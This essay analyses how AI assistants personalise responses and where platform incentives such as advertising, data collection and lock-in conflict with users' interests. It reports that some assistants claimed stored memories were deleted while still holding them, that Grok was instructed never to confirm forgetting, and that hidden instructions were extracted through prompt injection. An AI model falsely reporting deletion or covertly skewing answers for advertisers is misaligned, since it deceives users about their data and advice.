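# Conflicts between user interests and platform interests in AI personalisation

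## How AI systems learn about users, and whose interests are at stake

Personalisation means changing a system's output for one person using what that person has told it or what it has inferred about them. Search engines, online shops and video sites have personalised their results for decades. AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, which answer questions and carry out tasks in ordinary language, now personalise their responses using what people type to them. Some also use a person's email, photographs and search history. For example, an assistant with a stored note that a user is vegetarian can plan meals without asking about their diet again.

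The platform, meaning the company that runs the service and decides how to train and configure it, can use facts about users for its own purposes, such as selling advertising, keeping users coming back or gathering more facts. People disagree about how serious a conflict of interest this creates. Some think the two interests largely coincide, because people leave an assistant that serves them badly. Others think the pressure to earn money makes them diverge. Advocates of legal duties or of user-held data think the platform's good intentions are not enough, and that law or technical design has to keep the two interests separate.

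### Methods of personalisation

A language model, the program at the core of an assistant, turns input text into output text and by itself keeps nothing from one conversation to the next. Most personalisation therefore works by adding text about the user to the input, usually where the user does not see it. Sampson and Bogen (2025), in *It's (Getting) Personal*, a brief for the US digital-rights nonprofit Center for Democracy and Technology, sort the methods by where the information enters. It can enter through the model's context (the text it processes when it generates a reply), a long-term memory outside the model, fixed account settings, or further training of the model.

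The simplest way for an AI system to learn about a user is from the current conversation. A user who mentions living in Chicago's Wicker Park and asks for restaurants gets suggestions near Wicker Park. In longer conversations, the application sends earlier messages, or a summary of them, to the model with each new message. All of this text has to fit in the context window, the maximum amount of text the model can process at once. Users can scroll up and read what they typed, but they do not see any summary the software has made. With this method, a new session starts with no information from earlier ones, but the platform may still keep the logs for training or debugging.

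Custom instructions are text that the user writes once, such as "I'm a nurse, keep answers short". The platform stores the text in the user's account and adds it to every conversation. When OpenAI introduced the feature in 2023, a developer known as swyx extracted the hidden wording around the user's text, and the programmer Willison reproduced the result in *Prompt injected OpenAI's new Custom Instructions to see how it is implemented*. In that wording, OpenAI called the user's text a "user profile", described it as irrelevant to 99% of requests, and instructed the model to judge its relevance before answering. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Custom Instructions*, free users get 1,500 characters and subscribers on the higher plans get 5,000. Users can read, edit, delete and export the text, which makes this the most transparent of the methods. OpenAI also uses the text to improve its models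 unless the user opts out. Similarly, the software adds account settings such as age, language and location to the prompt or uses them to filter replies.

Memory stores facts or summaries from past conversations and supplies them to the model in later ones, so users don't have to write them out as they do with custom instructions. The first version of ChatGPT's memory, from April 2024, kept a list of short entries called "saved memories", which users can view and delete. OpenAI's *How does "Reference saved memories" work?* describes them as details the user has explicitly asked ChatGPT to remember.

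Users did not explicitly request most of the ChatGPT memory entries examined in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Das and colleagues, 2026). The study's 80 participants, all regular ChatGPT users, had requested their data under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, and donated it for research. The data contained 2,050 memory entries from 65 people. The researchers searched the message before each entry for phrases such as "remember" or "note that", and found one in only 4% of cases. Keyword matching misses requests worded differently, so the true share may be higher, but it would have to miss a great many for most entries to have been requested. OpenAI's fuller help page does allow ChatGPT to save useful details without being asked. The study also found that 28% of entries held personal data as the GDPR defines it and 52% held psychological information, most often a desire. One example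 entry notes a user's fear of failure in major career decisions. These percentages come from labels assigned by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, which agreed with the researchers' own labels 73% of the time on personal data and 93% on psychological content, so the 28% figure is less reliable.

In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process to ChatGPT that draws on whole past conversations, and in 2026 it rebuilt the memory system around that process. OpenAI's *Dreaming* explains that the software combines information from many chats into one memory and updates it over time, so that a trip planned for July is later remembered as a trip taken in July. According to Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*, recall of facts about the user rose from 67.9% in 2025 to 82.8% in 2026 in the company's tests, and adherence to the user's preferences rose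 from 55.3% to 71.3%.

Users can see a version of this on a summary page, which The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you* describes as a set of categories such as work, hobbies and travel. It is incomplete. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, the summary may omit details that are less relevant or "unsuitable for the summary", and the list of sources that sometimes appears under a reply may not show everything that shaped it. The option "Don't mention this again" reduces mentions of a fact but leaves the original chat in place. To remove the fact, the user has to delete the saved memory, the chat where it came up, and any file or connected app that contains it. (Whether deleted memories really disappear is a question that outside researchers have tested.)

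Years of chats will not fit in a model's context window, so the software has to select which passages to include, usually through retrieval-augmented generation. It converts each stored passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, does the same to the user's question, and copies the closest matches into the model's input. Because it compares meanings rather than keywords, an old remark about liking Thai food can turn up when the user asks what to have for lunch.

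Google's Personal Intelligence feature, launched in January 2026, lets Gemini retrieve data from Gmail, Google Photos, Search and YouTube. *Building Personal Intelligence*, a Google paper (Venkatachary, 2026), explains that one person's emails and photos often exceed the model's window of a million tokens (word fragments) by orders of magnitude. The model therefore searches the user's data and adds the useful pieces to its input. When a user asks for restaurants near the hotel on an upcoming trip, the model looks up the reservation, the flight's arrival time and the places where the user has eaten before.

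These connections are off by default, and users choose which apps to link. Subscribers who want the feature must let Gemini save their activity, and to include Photos they must also turn on face grouping and identify their own face. To remove a fact, they must delete the chats that mention it and disconnect the app that holds it. Google trains its models on prompts, replies and the "summaries, excerpts and inferences" that helped to produce the replies. It does not train directly on the Gmail inbox or the photo library, but a passage from an email can still reach training through this material.

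An inferred profile goes beyond what the user has said. Other AI models analyse a person's behaviour, compare it with that of other people, and predict traits or preferences, a process engineers call user modelling. The system supplies the result to the assistant together with the prompt, sometimes as a few lines of text but often as a compressed string of numbers. Users can see less of this process than of the other ways AI systems learn about them. Sampson and Bogen point out that it can be hard to determine which characteristics such a profile has captured, let alone show them to the user. Inferences can also be wrong for ordinary reasons. Venkatachary's examples include concert suggestions for a user who had bought heavy metal tickets for a brother, and an anniversary dinner for a partner the user is no longer with.

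In fine-tuning, developers train a model further on chosen examples, and what it learns is stored in its weights, the numbers that determine its output. Users have no list of entries to inspect, and removing a fact is difficult. Companies mostly fine-tune for a profession or a type of customer. In May 2025, Sampson and Bogen called it only "conceivable" that someone would fine-tune a model on a single account's history, perhaps on the user's own phone. Companies more commonly train the shared model on many people's chats, as OpenAI may do with personal accounts when the relevant setting is on. This changes the model for everyone, so it is not personalisation, but it is another way the platform benefits from users' conversations.

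### What each side wants

"User interests" covers three things that often differ. Momentary wants are what a person would choose right now, such as another video, a flattering reply or the more expensive headphones. Considered goals are what the person would endorse on reflection, such as spending less or finishing a degree. Welfare is what is good for someone whether or not they want it. For example, a user with an undiagnosed illness would benefit from seeing a doctor even if doing so is not among their wants or goals.

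Platforms observe users' momentary wants most easily because clicks and purchases record them, but the record is ambiguous. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Enable User-Governed Personalization Beyond Platform Boundaries*, note that a platform sees what users do but not why, such as whether a search for laptops is for work or for a gift. Stanford HAI's *The Future of Personal AI* (2026), the report of a workshop on AI memory, argues that a single conversation can contain more nuanced personal context than years of click logs. An assistant can therefore have a user's goals in the user's own words, which a shop seldom has. A user's welfare is harder to observe, and a platform that acts on its own idea of what is good for someone may override what they plainly asked for while selling them something.

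The platform, for its part, stands to gain revenue, return visits, data and lock-in.

Revenue comes from subscriptions, advertising and commissions on sales. *OpenAI makes revenue its 'north star' ahead of its planned IPO* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in December 2026 a memo from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made "time-discounted revenue", meaning expected future income converted to its present value, the company's main measure. A Chinese account of the memo, *OpenAI冲刺IPO* (凤凰网, 2026), adds that Brockman told staff to stop concentrating on indirect measures such as weekly users, which still need a further step to become revenue. OpenAI had 1.2 billion weekly users, of whom 100 million paid for a subscription, so about eleven in twelve could bring in money only by some other route or by subscribing later.

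Engagement is the measured use of a service, including return visits, session length, clicks and thumbs-up ratings. Return visits help a platform earn revenue, and they are also some evidence that users find the service worthwhile.

User data can improve AI models and sharpen predictions about each user. Wang and colleagues describe a cycle in which more users generate more behavioural data, the data improve the models, and better models attract more users. Personalisation can also create lock-in, or reluctance to switch. An assistant that has learned about someone for two years is more useful to them than a rival that starts from nothing, and it keeps this advantage for as long as the user cannot transfer the accumulated context. Stanford HAI observe that the companies best placed to build up this context also benefit most from keeping it on their own platforms.

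Subscriptions do not remove the conflict. A company funded by monthly fees has less need to sell its users' attention, but it still has to keep them from cancelling. Sampson and Bogen think this may be reason enough to collect intimate data, and that in extreme cases a product built to retain subscribers could become addictive.

### One fact about headphones

Suppose a user tells an assistant in March that they are trying to spend less, and the software stores a note of this. When the user asks in June which headphones to buy, the software retrieves the note and adds it to the model's input.

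The line can improve the answer. The assistant might start with an inexpensive pair that is good enough, mention refurbished models, or ask whether new ear pads would fix the old ones. This serves the user's considered goal, possibly at the expense of a momentary want for something nicer. The line could also make the answer worse, because this user may have cut back on restaurants to afford good headphones. Venkatachary describes a failure that Google calls "tunnel vision", in which the model relies too heavily on one personal detail. For example, a user with a marathon coming up asks about socks, and the model offers only running socks.

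A platform can also use the same line to choose an advertisement. If it treats the line as a sign of price sensitivity, it might advertise a discount retailer, which could suit the user well, or a buy-now-pay-later loan, which probably would not. Regulators and advertisers usually distinguish contextual advertising, which matches the current page or question, from behavioural advertising, which matches the person's past behaviour. Sampson and Bogen argue that personalised assistants blur this distinction because remembered behaviour shapes the conversation, which then serves as the context for advertising.

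The platform could also use a user's stated goal of saving money to time a subscription offer. The user would probably turn down the full price, but might accept a discount if they reach the limit of the free service halfway through comparing headphones. If the subscription saves them more than it costs, both sides gain. But if the offer works mainly because it interrupts them at an inconvenient moment, the platform has used their goal to work out how to undermine it.

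Finally, the line can prompt the assistant to ask a question. Any decent shop assistant would ask "How much do you want to spend?" But "What are you saving for?" might lead the user to mention a wedding, a debt or a lost job. The answer would hardly affect the choice of headphones, but it would be worth a good deal to a lender. It could also help the assistant draw up a budget for the user next month, so the user can't be sure why the assistant asked.

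All four cases involve the same stored fact and the same method of retrieving it. Whom the personalisation serves depends on the objective, the quantity that the platform trains or configures the system to increase, so it cannot be determined just from knowing what data the platform holds. The memory tests that OpenAI describes in *Dreaming* reward the model for correctly using the relevant facts about the user. In one of the company's examples, a user is buying camera equipment, and the better answer recommends a product compatible with what the user already owns. A system could score very well on that measure even if the user should not buy anything.

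OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, a commentary on the company's published rules for how its models should behave, says that OpenAI intends to optimise the model's responses for user benefit, not for revenue or for time on the site that does the user no good. This is the right kind of promise because it covers the system's purpose and not only the information it has about users. However, it is still a statement of intent, and it covers only the model's responses. Other software may choose which advertisement to show or when to make an offer.

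The distinction also matters for what users can control. Sampson and Bogen describe a person who tells a chatbot about a health condition to get answers about symptoms and treatment, but does not want that information to influence advertising or unrelated replies. Deleting the memory would stop both the advertising based on it and the help. The user needs a way to limit what the information is used for, but Sampson and Bogen doubt that people can manage such limits by hand across the dozens or hundreds of services they use.

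Recommender systems, which rank products, posts and videos for each user, are the nearest precedent for personalised AI assistants. From the early 1990s they relied on collaborative filtering, which predicts that people who agreed in the past will agree again. Amazon extended it to millions of products, and from the mid-2010s YouTube and Meta built neural networks that learn from billions of interactions. Targeted advertising used similar records of behaviour and was criticised for relying on race, gender or health, directly or through correlated data. These systems could optimise only for what they could measure. Stanford HAI argue that when engagement is the main target, a system learns what reliably gets a reaction instead of what supports lasting progress. Assistants have the same problem, with two differences. Users tell them their goals directly, which gives designers a better target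 than clicks. Assistants also compose advice themselves, whereas recommenders choose among things other people have made, so a badly chosen objective can affect the wording of an answer as well as the order of a list.

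## The case that personalisation serves users and platforms together

If an assistant's objective determines whom its personalisation serves, a company that sells advice may have good commercial reasons to choose one that serves users. OpenAI and the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a US technology-policy think tank, hold roughly this position. They accept that a platform could misuse what it knows about people, but they think that it would usually lose more than it gained by doing so, and that most personalisation is what users want.

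### Better help, and people choose it

The fullest statement of this position is *How Personalization Drives Consumer Choice and Autonomy*, published in May 2026 by Daniel Castro, president of the think tank ITIF. Castro proposes "practical autonomy", the ability to get what one wants when there are far too many options to compare, whereas critics of personalisation tend to treat autonomy as freedom from influence. His idea draws on the cognitive scientist Herbert Simon's argument that abundant information makes attention scarce. Nobody can look through the hundreds of millions of products in an online marketplace, so he argues that a filter based on a person's needs helps them pursue their own goals, as long as they can overrule it, as a driver can ignore the suggested route.

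ITIF infers that people want personalisation mostly from how they behave. Phone owners spent several billion dollars a year on ringtones in the mid-2000s. By 2016, Netflix was reporting that recommendations drove more than 80% of viewing. In surveys, people say they worry about data collection, but they keep using personalised services and even pay for them, a pattern known as the privacy paradox. ITIF concludes that the practical benefits outweigh an abstract worry. It adds that earlier alarms faded, citing radio-frequency tags, which activists called "spy chips" but which ended up mostly in toll passes, hotel keycards and stock control.

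This is good evidence that people value personalisation, but weaker evidence that they accept everything a platform does with their data. The Netflix figure measures how much recommendations affect viewing, not whether viewers were glad of the result. People also take a service and its data practices as a bundle, so liking the service does not amount to choosing the practices. For example, ITIF's own history of the web describes how a Netscape engineer, Lou Montulli, developed cookies in 1994 so that online shops could remember a shopping cart, and how companies were using them to track people for advertising by the late 1990s. ITIF accepts part of this point, since it wants regulators to act against manipulation, discrimination and fraud, but it objects to rules that restrict memory or inference as such.

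Advertising can be a form of tailored help. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, once called ads a "last resort", but in an interview reported in Search Engine Land's *Sam Altman’s ChatGPT pivot*, he praised Instagram's ads for showing him things worth buying that he would never have found otherwise. If ads are like that, matching them more closely to the user benefits the user, the advertiser and the platform.

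### Users can refuse

People differ in how much they mind advertising and data use, so a set of controls may suit them better than one rule for everyone. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a February launch in which users could dismiss an ad, see why it had appeared, delete their advertising data, stop the use of past chats and memory for ads, or turn off ad personalisation. Free users could also avoid ads by accepting fewer daily messages, and the Plus and Pro subscriptions had no ads. ITIF would also let people take their stored context to a rival service, but it opposes constant consent prompts because they make a tool tiresome to use, which reduces practical autonomy.

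The platform sets the price of avoiding ads. According to *ChatGPT Shows Ads*, OpenAI promised always to offer an ad-free plan but left open the possibility of ads in other paid tiers, which could make avoiding them more expensive. Charging to remove ads seems fair, since computing costs money and someone who declines both ads and fees is asking other users to pay. OpenAI also announced no charge for turning off ad *personalisation*. A bigger limitation is that these settings control what reaches the advertising system but do not let users inspect or change what the assistant was trained to do, so users have to rely on the company for that.

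### Advertising pays for access

About eleven in twelve weekly ChatGPT users do not pay for it. OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) presents ads as a way to give these users more use of the product with fewer limits. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, made the same argument in Bloomberg's *OpenAI CFO Defends Ads in ChatGPT as ‘Strong Business Model’* (2026), saying that the mission is to benefit humanity, "not for the benefit of humanity who can pay". Asad Awan, an OpenAI executive, illustrated it in the OpenAI Podcast's *The Thinking Behind Ads in ChatGPT* (2026) by describing the frustration of asking five questions and then being cut off.

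Ads were still covering only a small part of the cost of providing access, though that part was growing fast. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reports that in August, less than 200 days after launch, advertising revenue reached a rate of $1 billion a year. That is under a dollar a year for each of more than a billion weekly users. *ChatGPT Shows Ads* puts OpenAI's computing costs for 2025 at over $9 billion.

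An assistant can also be free without containing ads. Two days before OpenAI's announcement in January, Google said it had no current plans for ads in the Gemini app (Goldman, 2026). But Google earns a great deal from ads elsewhere, and a company without that income needs another way to fund free access.

### Who gains when a platform adds ads

Ji, Xu and Feng (2026), in *Monetizing Intelligence*, built an economic model of this choice. A single platform with no rivals offers a menu of plans. Each plan has a quality q (a more capable model, more computation per answer or a larger allowance), an advertising intensity α between 0 and 1, and a price T. Users differ in one respect, θ, which is how much they would pay for an extra unit of quality. It ranges evenly from 0 to 1, and the platform cannot see any individual's value. A user's benefit from a plan is:

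θ × q × (1 − δα) − T

Here δ is the share of quality that a full load of advertising destroys. It represents the loss from recommendations that fit the user less well and from users who withhold useful details because they do not want them used for ads. The platform earns the price plus advertising revenue. Advertising revenue rises with quality because a better conversation reveals more clearly what the user might buy. Computing costs rise with the square of quality.

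Since the platform cannot see θ, it cannot stop a keen user from taking a cheap plan. Whenever it improves the cheap plan, it has to lower the premium price to keep keen users from switching. If subscriptions are its only source of revenue, the lower half of users therefore get no useful service. Many of them would pay more than the service costs to provide, but the platform would lose more in premium revenue than it gained from serving them.

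Advertising changes the sum, because each unit of quality supplied to these users now brings in ad revenue too. Ji and colleagues plot a case in which full advertising destroys 60% of quality. Their formulas divide users into four groups:

| Users, ranked by how much they value quality | Plan with advertising | Compared with subscriptions only |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest 25% | Full ads, no useful service | No change |
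| 25% to 67% | Full ads, higher quality | Better off |
| 67% to 85% | Some ads, lower quality | Worse off |
| Top 15% | No ads, same quality | Worse off, because the price is higher |

The access argument holds for the second group, some of whom had no access before. They all still pay a fee, much as ChatGPT Go subscribers pay $8 a month and see ads. The top group sees no ads but still loses. Because the middle plans they could switch to have become worse, the platform can charge premium users more for the same service.

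At these settings, the top group loses more than everyone below it gains combined. But I would not rely too heavily on that total, because the model measures benefit by willingness to pay.

A poor student who would benefit greatly from the help counts for less than a well-paid consultant who would benefit slightly. Ji and colleagues also find that the sum of users' benefit and the platform's profit always rises across the range of cases they study.

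Limits on advertising can help users or hurt them. In an example where full advertising destroys 90% of quality, total consumer benefit is 0.049 with a cap at 78% of the maximum, 0.042 with a complete ban and 0.032 with no limit. The moderate cap reduces the damage and keeps some of the revenue that pays for quality. The platform's interests conflict with its users' here, since left to itself it would choose no limit, the worst of the three for them. But wherever some users still get no useful service, as in the table, a slight limit makes consumers worse off overall than no limit, because people at the margin lose their service.

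The interests of users and the platform align most closely when computing gets cheaper. When costs fall in the model and the best attainable quality rises accordingly, more people get ad-free service, and no user gets lower quality, sees more ads or is otherwise worse off. The platform's profit does not fall, and its ad revenue can grow because the remaining ads appear in more valuable conversations. In one numerical example, halving the cost raised ad revenue by about 3.6%.

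These results follow from the model's assumptions, not from data about any real service. An especially important assumption is that users know how much advertising degrades each plan when they choose it. The model therefore doesn't cover a platform that secretly skewed its answers, which the argument from trust is meant to address.

### Trust as a discipline

Before ChatGPT had ads, its head, Nick Turley, said that its appeal lay in giving the best answer with "no other stakeholder in the middle" (quoted in *If we use AI to make decisions for us*, 2025). Search Engine Land reported a similar view from Altman, who said that taking money to rank a worse hotel above a better one would be "probably catastrophic" for ChatGPT. Awan says that OpenAI ranks user trust first, then value to the user, value to the advertiser and revenue. Awan considers an ad a failure, even if it leads to a sale, when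 the buyer later wonders whether their phone was listening.

*An Economic Framework for Generative Engines* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) formalises this argument. In its model, a company chooses whether to include an ad in each answer to a non-subscriber. Ads bring in money immediately but make users more likely to leave. Ad-free answers build up good experience, which keeps users and eventually leads some to subscribe. The company does best by showing an ad only when the immediate revenue is at least as large as the future value it gives up. In a simulation with 500 users over 20 periods, showing ads every time earned more at first, but then lost users and slowed subscriptions. Switching to ad-free answers later did not fully repair the damage.

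The company in this model still shows plenty of ads. It spares the users most likely to leave, who may not be the ones advertising harms most. It also shows fewer ads the more weight it gives to future income. This matters for OpenAI, whose December memo made time-discounted revenue its main measure only months after the company had called trust its "North Star". The two goals are compatible if the company is patient and users leave when it betrays their trust. Users will leave only if they notice bad service, have somewhere else to go, and judge the assistant by how its advice turns out.

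Bias is difficult to notice because a biased answer can look like an honest one. Reuters Institute's *Advertising was always going to come for AI chatbots* imagines a chatbot that puts Lavazza at the top of a list of coffees because Lavazza pays, and calls such advertising "functionally invisible". In Zhang and colleagues' model, users leave because of the ads they encounter, so a bias that nobody noticed could bring in money without driving users away. The best reply is that not everyone has to notice, because researchers, journalists and competitors can test the answers and publicise what they find. Anthropic, which makes the rival assistant Claude, ran Super Bowl commercials about a chatbot-like trainer slipping a product plug into fitness advice. Altman answered that OpenAI would never do this because "our users would reject that", according to Tom's Guide's *'So clearly dishonest'* (2026).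 Rivals evidently do exert pressure, but personalisation makes outside testing harder because two people who ask the same question may get different answers for good reasons.

Even users who notice may stay. Pixel Envy's *Ads in Artificial Intelligence* points out that Google search, Instagram and YouTube filled up with ads, annoyed their users and kept growing. Defenders can answer that assistants face stronger competition, including from Anthropic, which carries no ads. Zhang and colleagues find that better rivals reduce the share of questions on which ads are worth showing. The pressure on platforms to serve users therefore depends on the state of the market and on how easily people can take their stored context with them. Competition also only requires a platform to be better than the alternatives, which may be well short of the best it could do.

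It is even harder for users to judge an assistant by its results. Someone who buys the recommended headphones will probably like them and never find out that a cheaper pair would have done just as well. The effects of bad career or financial advice may take years to show. Altman has argued that Google's search ads depend on Google "doing badly", because if it gave the best answer, nobody would need to buy a place above it. Google's business has prospered nonetheless. Awan replies that a search ends when the answer arrives, whereas a personal assistant needs a long relationship in which people share their most important information. Over that time, users have more chance to notice a pattern of poor advice, and the company has more to lose.

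OpenAI reported in March 2026 that ads had had no effect on its measures of consumer trust. This could be because the ads were harmless or because users could not detect the harm. Some people may be wary even without evidence of harm. Ji and colleagues cite a survey by the research company Zappi in which 27% of 1,000 US users of AI assistants said that advertising would make them less willing to use personalisation. Such wariness puts pressure on platforms, because an assistant that knows less about its users gives them worse help. But the pressure falls on a platform with honest, clearly labelled ads as well as on one that skews its answers to favour advertisers.

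## The case that platform incentives turn personalisation against users

Competition and trust protect users only if they can notice bad service and leave. Miranda Bogen thinks an assistant's memory makes both harder. She worked on AI policy at Meta, is now chief technologist at the Center for Democracy and Technology, and wrote the brief on personalisation methods with Sampson. In her July 2025 essay, *Personalized AI is rerunning the worst part of social media's playbook*, she predicts that assistants will have "an insatiable appetite for private data". In her account, AI companies need enormous sums for computing and US consumer protection is weak, so even a company without malice will use what it knows about people to influence what they buy, what they believe and how long they stay.

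Bogen's evidence is mostly historical. Social networks and advertisers also promised to make their products more relevant, and she argues that their systems led people towards extreme videos and withheld housing opportunities on the basis of stereotypes. Helen Toner, who published Bogen's essay, recalls accounts of Facebook identifying moments when users felt worthless and selling that information to advertisers.

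The argument rests on three mechanisms, each of which could exist without the others. First, every new use of personal data gives a company a reason to collect more. Second, lock-in makes it hard for users to switch to a rival. Third, the company combines facts about someone's health, work and money in one profile, where it can use any of them for any purpose.

### The appetite for data

An assistant that can see a user's calendar can plan their week, and it could plan it better if it could also read their email. Data collected for one feature is then available for the next. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) contain many examples. Between August and October 2026, OpenAI let users connect their Apple messages, credit reports and iCloud mail, extended bank-account connections to free users in the US, and added a tool that takes notes on meetings. A shopping feature that shows users how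 clothes would look on them keeps their selfie for next time. An optional feature called Computer History, which Axios' *What happens to the secrets you share with AI* covered in August, keeps a record of the apps and websites a person uses.

Users choose these connections, and most have an obvious benefit. For example, a budget based on real spending is better than one based on guesses. ITIF's general reply to critics is that personalisation can't work without personal data. The list therefore shows that collection is growing, but not that it exceeds what users want.

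ChatGPT's Health feature is a more revealing example. Since 14 September 2026, the default for new users who connect their health data has been to let ChatGPT use it whenever it is relevant, without asking each time. Sensitive actions, such as emailing the data to someone, still need approval. OpenAI explained the change by saying that more than 70% of Health users had already chosen this option. That is a reasonable way to pick a default, but new users who would rather be asked now have to find the setting.

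Advertising also creates a demand for purchase data, because a company that wants to prove an ad worked needs to know whether the person who saw it bought the product. According to The Keyword, OpenAI's US privacy policy of 30 April 2026 disclosed that OpenAI receives such data from advertisers for this purpose. The policy also disclosed that OpenAI shares cookie and device identifiers with marketing partners. The company turned on marketing cookies by default for free users, who can opt out.

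But companies have reason to collect personal data even without advertising, since subscription services also use what they know about people to keep them. The order in which OpenAI releases features fits this explanation. Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026) reports that in May the company offered enhanced personalisation first to Plus and Pro subscribers, who see no ads. OpenAI also started with these subscribers when it introduced its rebuilt memory and its credit-score feature. Cost probably explains part of this, since OpenAI says it had to cut the computing needed for the new memory about fivefold before it could offer it to free users. Still, a company that collected data mainly for advertising would have more reason to start with the people who see the ads.

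Apple shows that a company can resist the incentive to collect personal data. It handles AI requests on the user's own device where it can, and says its cloud system uses data only to fulfil the request. But as Axios points out, this limits how much of a person's history Apple can keep for personalisation.

### Defaults and deletion

Assistants also store much that users never asked them to. Dash and colleagues found that few ChatGPT memories follow a request, and a larger, quite different sample supports this. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026) examined 7,051 memory entries from 766 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, who had donated their ChatGPT histories in February 2026. A similar keyword search, in four languages and allowing for misspellings, found a request before fewer than 5% of entries. Both studies cover the older list of saved memories. ChatGPT's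 memory is now based on a background process that does not rely on requests.

Whether memory runs in the first place depends partly on where the user lives. In June 2025 OpenAI extended its memory of past chats to free users. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI brings longer-term memory feature to free ChatGPT users* (2025), the company switched it on automatically for anyone who already had memory enabled, except in the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland, where users first saw a prompt. BGR described a similar division for saved memories, which were on by default everywhere but the EU. Google also activated memory by default in 2025 and left users to opt out, according to Ireri (2025), in *What We Risk When AI Systems Remember*. (Gathoni Ireri researches manipulation by AI systems at the ILINA Program, an AI governance organisation in Kenya.)

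The European exceptions suggest that asking users first is technically easy and that companies do it when they have a legal reason to. Some newer features, including Google's connections to Gmail and Photos and OpenAI's Computer History, are off by default everywhere. These collect much more than a list of remembered facts, so companies may have judged that users would object to finding them already on.

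Deleting an assistant's stored memories is harder than switching its memory off. In tests by Bogen's team, some systems deleted memories on request. Others indicated that a memory was gone, but further questioning showed that they still held the fact and were only suppressing it. Bogen also notes that xAI instructed its chatbot, Grok, never to confirm to users that it had forgotten something. She reads this as a way round the difficulty of guaranteeing that an AI system has forgotten.

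*Your Chatbot’s Memory of You Can Shape the Information You See* (2026), an article in the Columbia Journalism Review, has since repeated the deletion result as an established finding, which the evidence doesn't justify. The essay gives no count of trials and no transcript. One reader commented below it that they had tried and failed to reproduce the result with ChatGPT, and pointed out that it was missing from the longer brief. One failed attempt doesn't refute the result, because these systems change often and give different answers to the same question.

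A fact may also survive deletion because the user deleted the saved memory but not the chat it came from, or the chat but not the memory. OpenAI may also keep logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days, for safety and debugging. When a user deletes a fact in one place and later sees it again, the cause may therefore be confusing design rather than a false promise. Either way, someone who tried to remove a diagnosis from their profile may find that it is still there.

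### Lock-in

Language models from different companies work in similar ways, so users can switch whenever a competitor releases a better one. Bogen argues that AI companies probably hope to use accumulated personal data to discourage switching. Even a company that sells no advertising has a reason to do this, because subscribers who leave stop paying. Android Authority's *Gemini launches memory and chat import feature* similarly said in March 2026 that people tended to stay with one chatbot to keep their history, even though other chatbots may have caught up with ChatGPT's features and test scores.

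That article was about a tool that lets users take their history with them, which is the obvious reply to Bogen. Google's *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps* explains how to download chats from ChatGPT or Claude and upload them to Gemini, a process that can take up to a day. Anthropic's *Import and export your memory from Claude* describes transfers in both directions, available on every plan, including the free one. Engadget's *Here's how to switch from ChatGPT to Claude without losing any information*, published in July 2026, says the move takes a little copying and pasting.

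These tools weaken the argument considerably. Competitors gain by making it easy for users to switch to them, so the market produces a remedy, at least for facts that can be written down. Less of the other information can be transferred. ChatGPT's memory summary leaves things out, and another company's system could not use a profile stored as a string of numbers. Users also have to reconnect their bank, email and health records. But a full chat history contains most of the information behind the profile, and a new assistant could rebuild much of the profile from it. Proposals for portable memory aim to make this easier.

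When a user imports their data into a new service, the old company keeps its copy until the user deletes it, so someone who switches twice may leave the same medical history with three companies.

Estimates of how strongly memory keeps people from switching assistants are still predictions. Google evidently expected the effect to be large enough to justify building a tool to counter it, but that doesn't show how large the effect is. Measuring it would require knowing how many people wanted to leave an assistant but stayed because of what it remembered.

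### Health, work and money in one profile

People tell their doctor, their employer and their bank different things. Under Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, which Zaman and Hoque apply to ChatGPT, moving information out of the setting where someone shared it violates privacy if it breaks that setting's norms. A general-purpose assistant removes the separation between settings because the same product drafts the email to the boss, explains the blood test and helps with the budget. Bogen asks what would stop the assistant from using all of this information when the person wants career advice, or when their AI agent negotiates with a life insurer. Ireri adds that hardly any other person knows us across a whole lifetime, which limits how much any one person can influence us.

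Dash and colleagues found health information in the ChatGPT memories of 35% of their participants, even though OpenAI said it trained the system not to remember sensitive details unless asked. Zaman and Hoque report that 41% of the entries in their sample contained health disclosures, compared with 21% of conversations.

Nearly two-thirds of the entries behind the 41% figure were what the researchers call socio-demographic proxies, meaning facts such as age or occupation given as background to a health question. The AI model that labelled the entries rated 82% of all entries as posing no privacy risk. It rated 3.6% as high or extreme risk, the same share as for the conversations, and a smaller share of the health entries concerned symptoms. The counts therefore do not support the paper's claim that memory disproportionately keeps high-risk diagnoses. Memory does change how long a fact lasts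 and what is stored alongside it. If someone asks about a cough one evening, the system can store a line stating that the user has a persistent cough, next to their age and job.

OpenAI also encourages some of the mixing. In September 2026 it let users on every plan connect several accounts to the same plugin, and suggested using personal and work accounts in one conversation. This helps users find a free evening, but it also means the same prompt can draw on an employer's emails and a family's emails.

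Meta is the clearest case of a platform reusing people's conversations for its own benefit. Since December 2025 it has used their conversations with its assistant, Meta AI, to target advertising. According to an August 2026 Axios report, Meta can use these interactions, including some conversations through its smart glasses, to personalise content and ads across its services. A question to Meta AI can therefore affect what someone sees on Instagram.

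Meta says it excludes chats about some sensitive subjects, such as religion, health and politics, from its ad targeting. It has also begun to offer an "Incognito Chat" whose contents it does not store. The excluded topics listed by Axios do not include money or work, although the full list may be longer. Excluding conversations by topic can also miss indirect evidence, since a person who asks about stairlifts and ground-floor flats has revealed something about their health without mentioning it.

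According to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, as updated in October 2026, the company may use past chats and memories to select ads inside ChatGPT if ad personalisation is on. It does not give conversations to advertisers or place ads next to discussions of personal health or politics. Personalised ads were not initially available in the European Economic Area or Switzerland.

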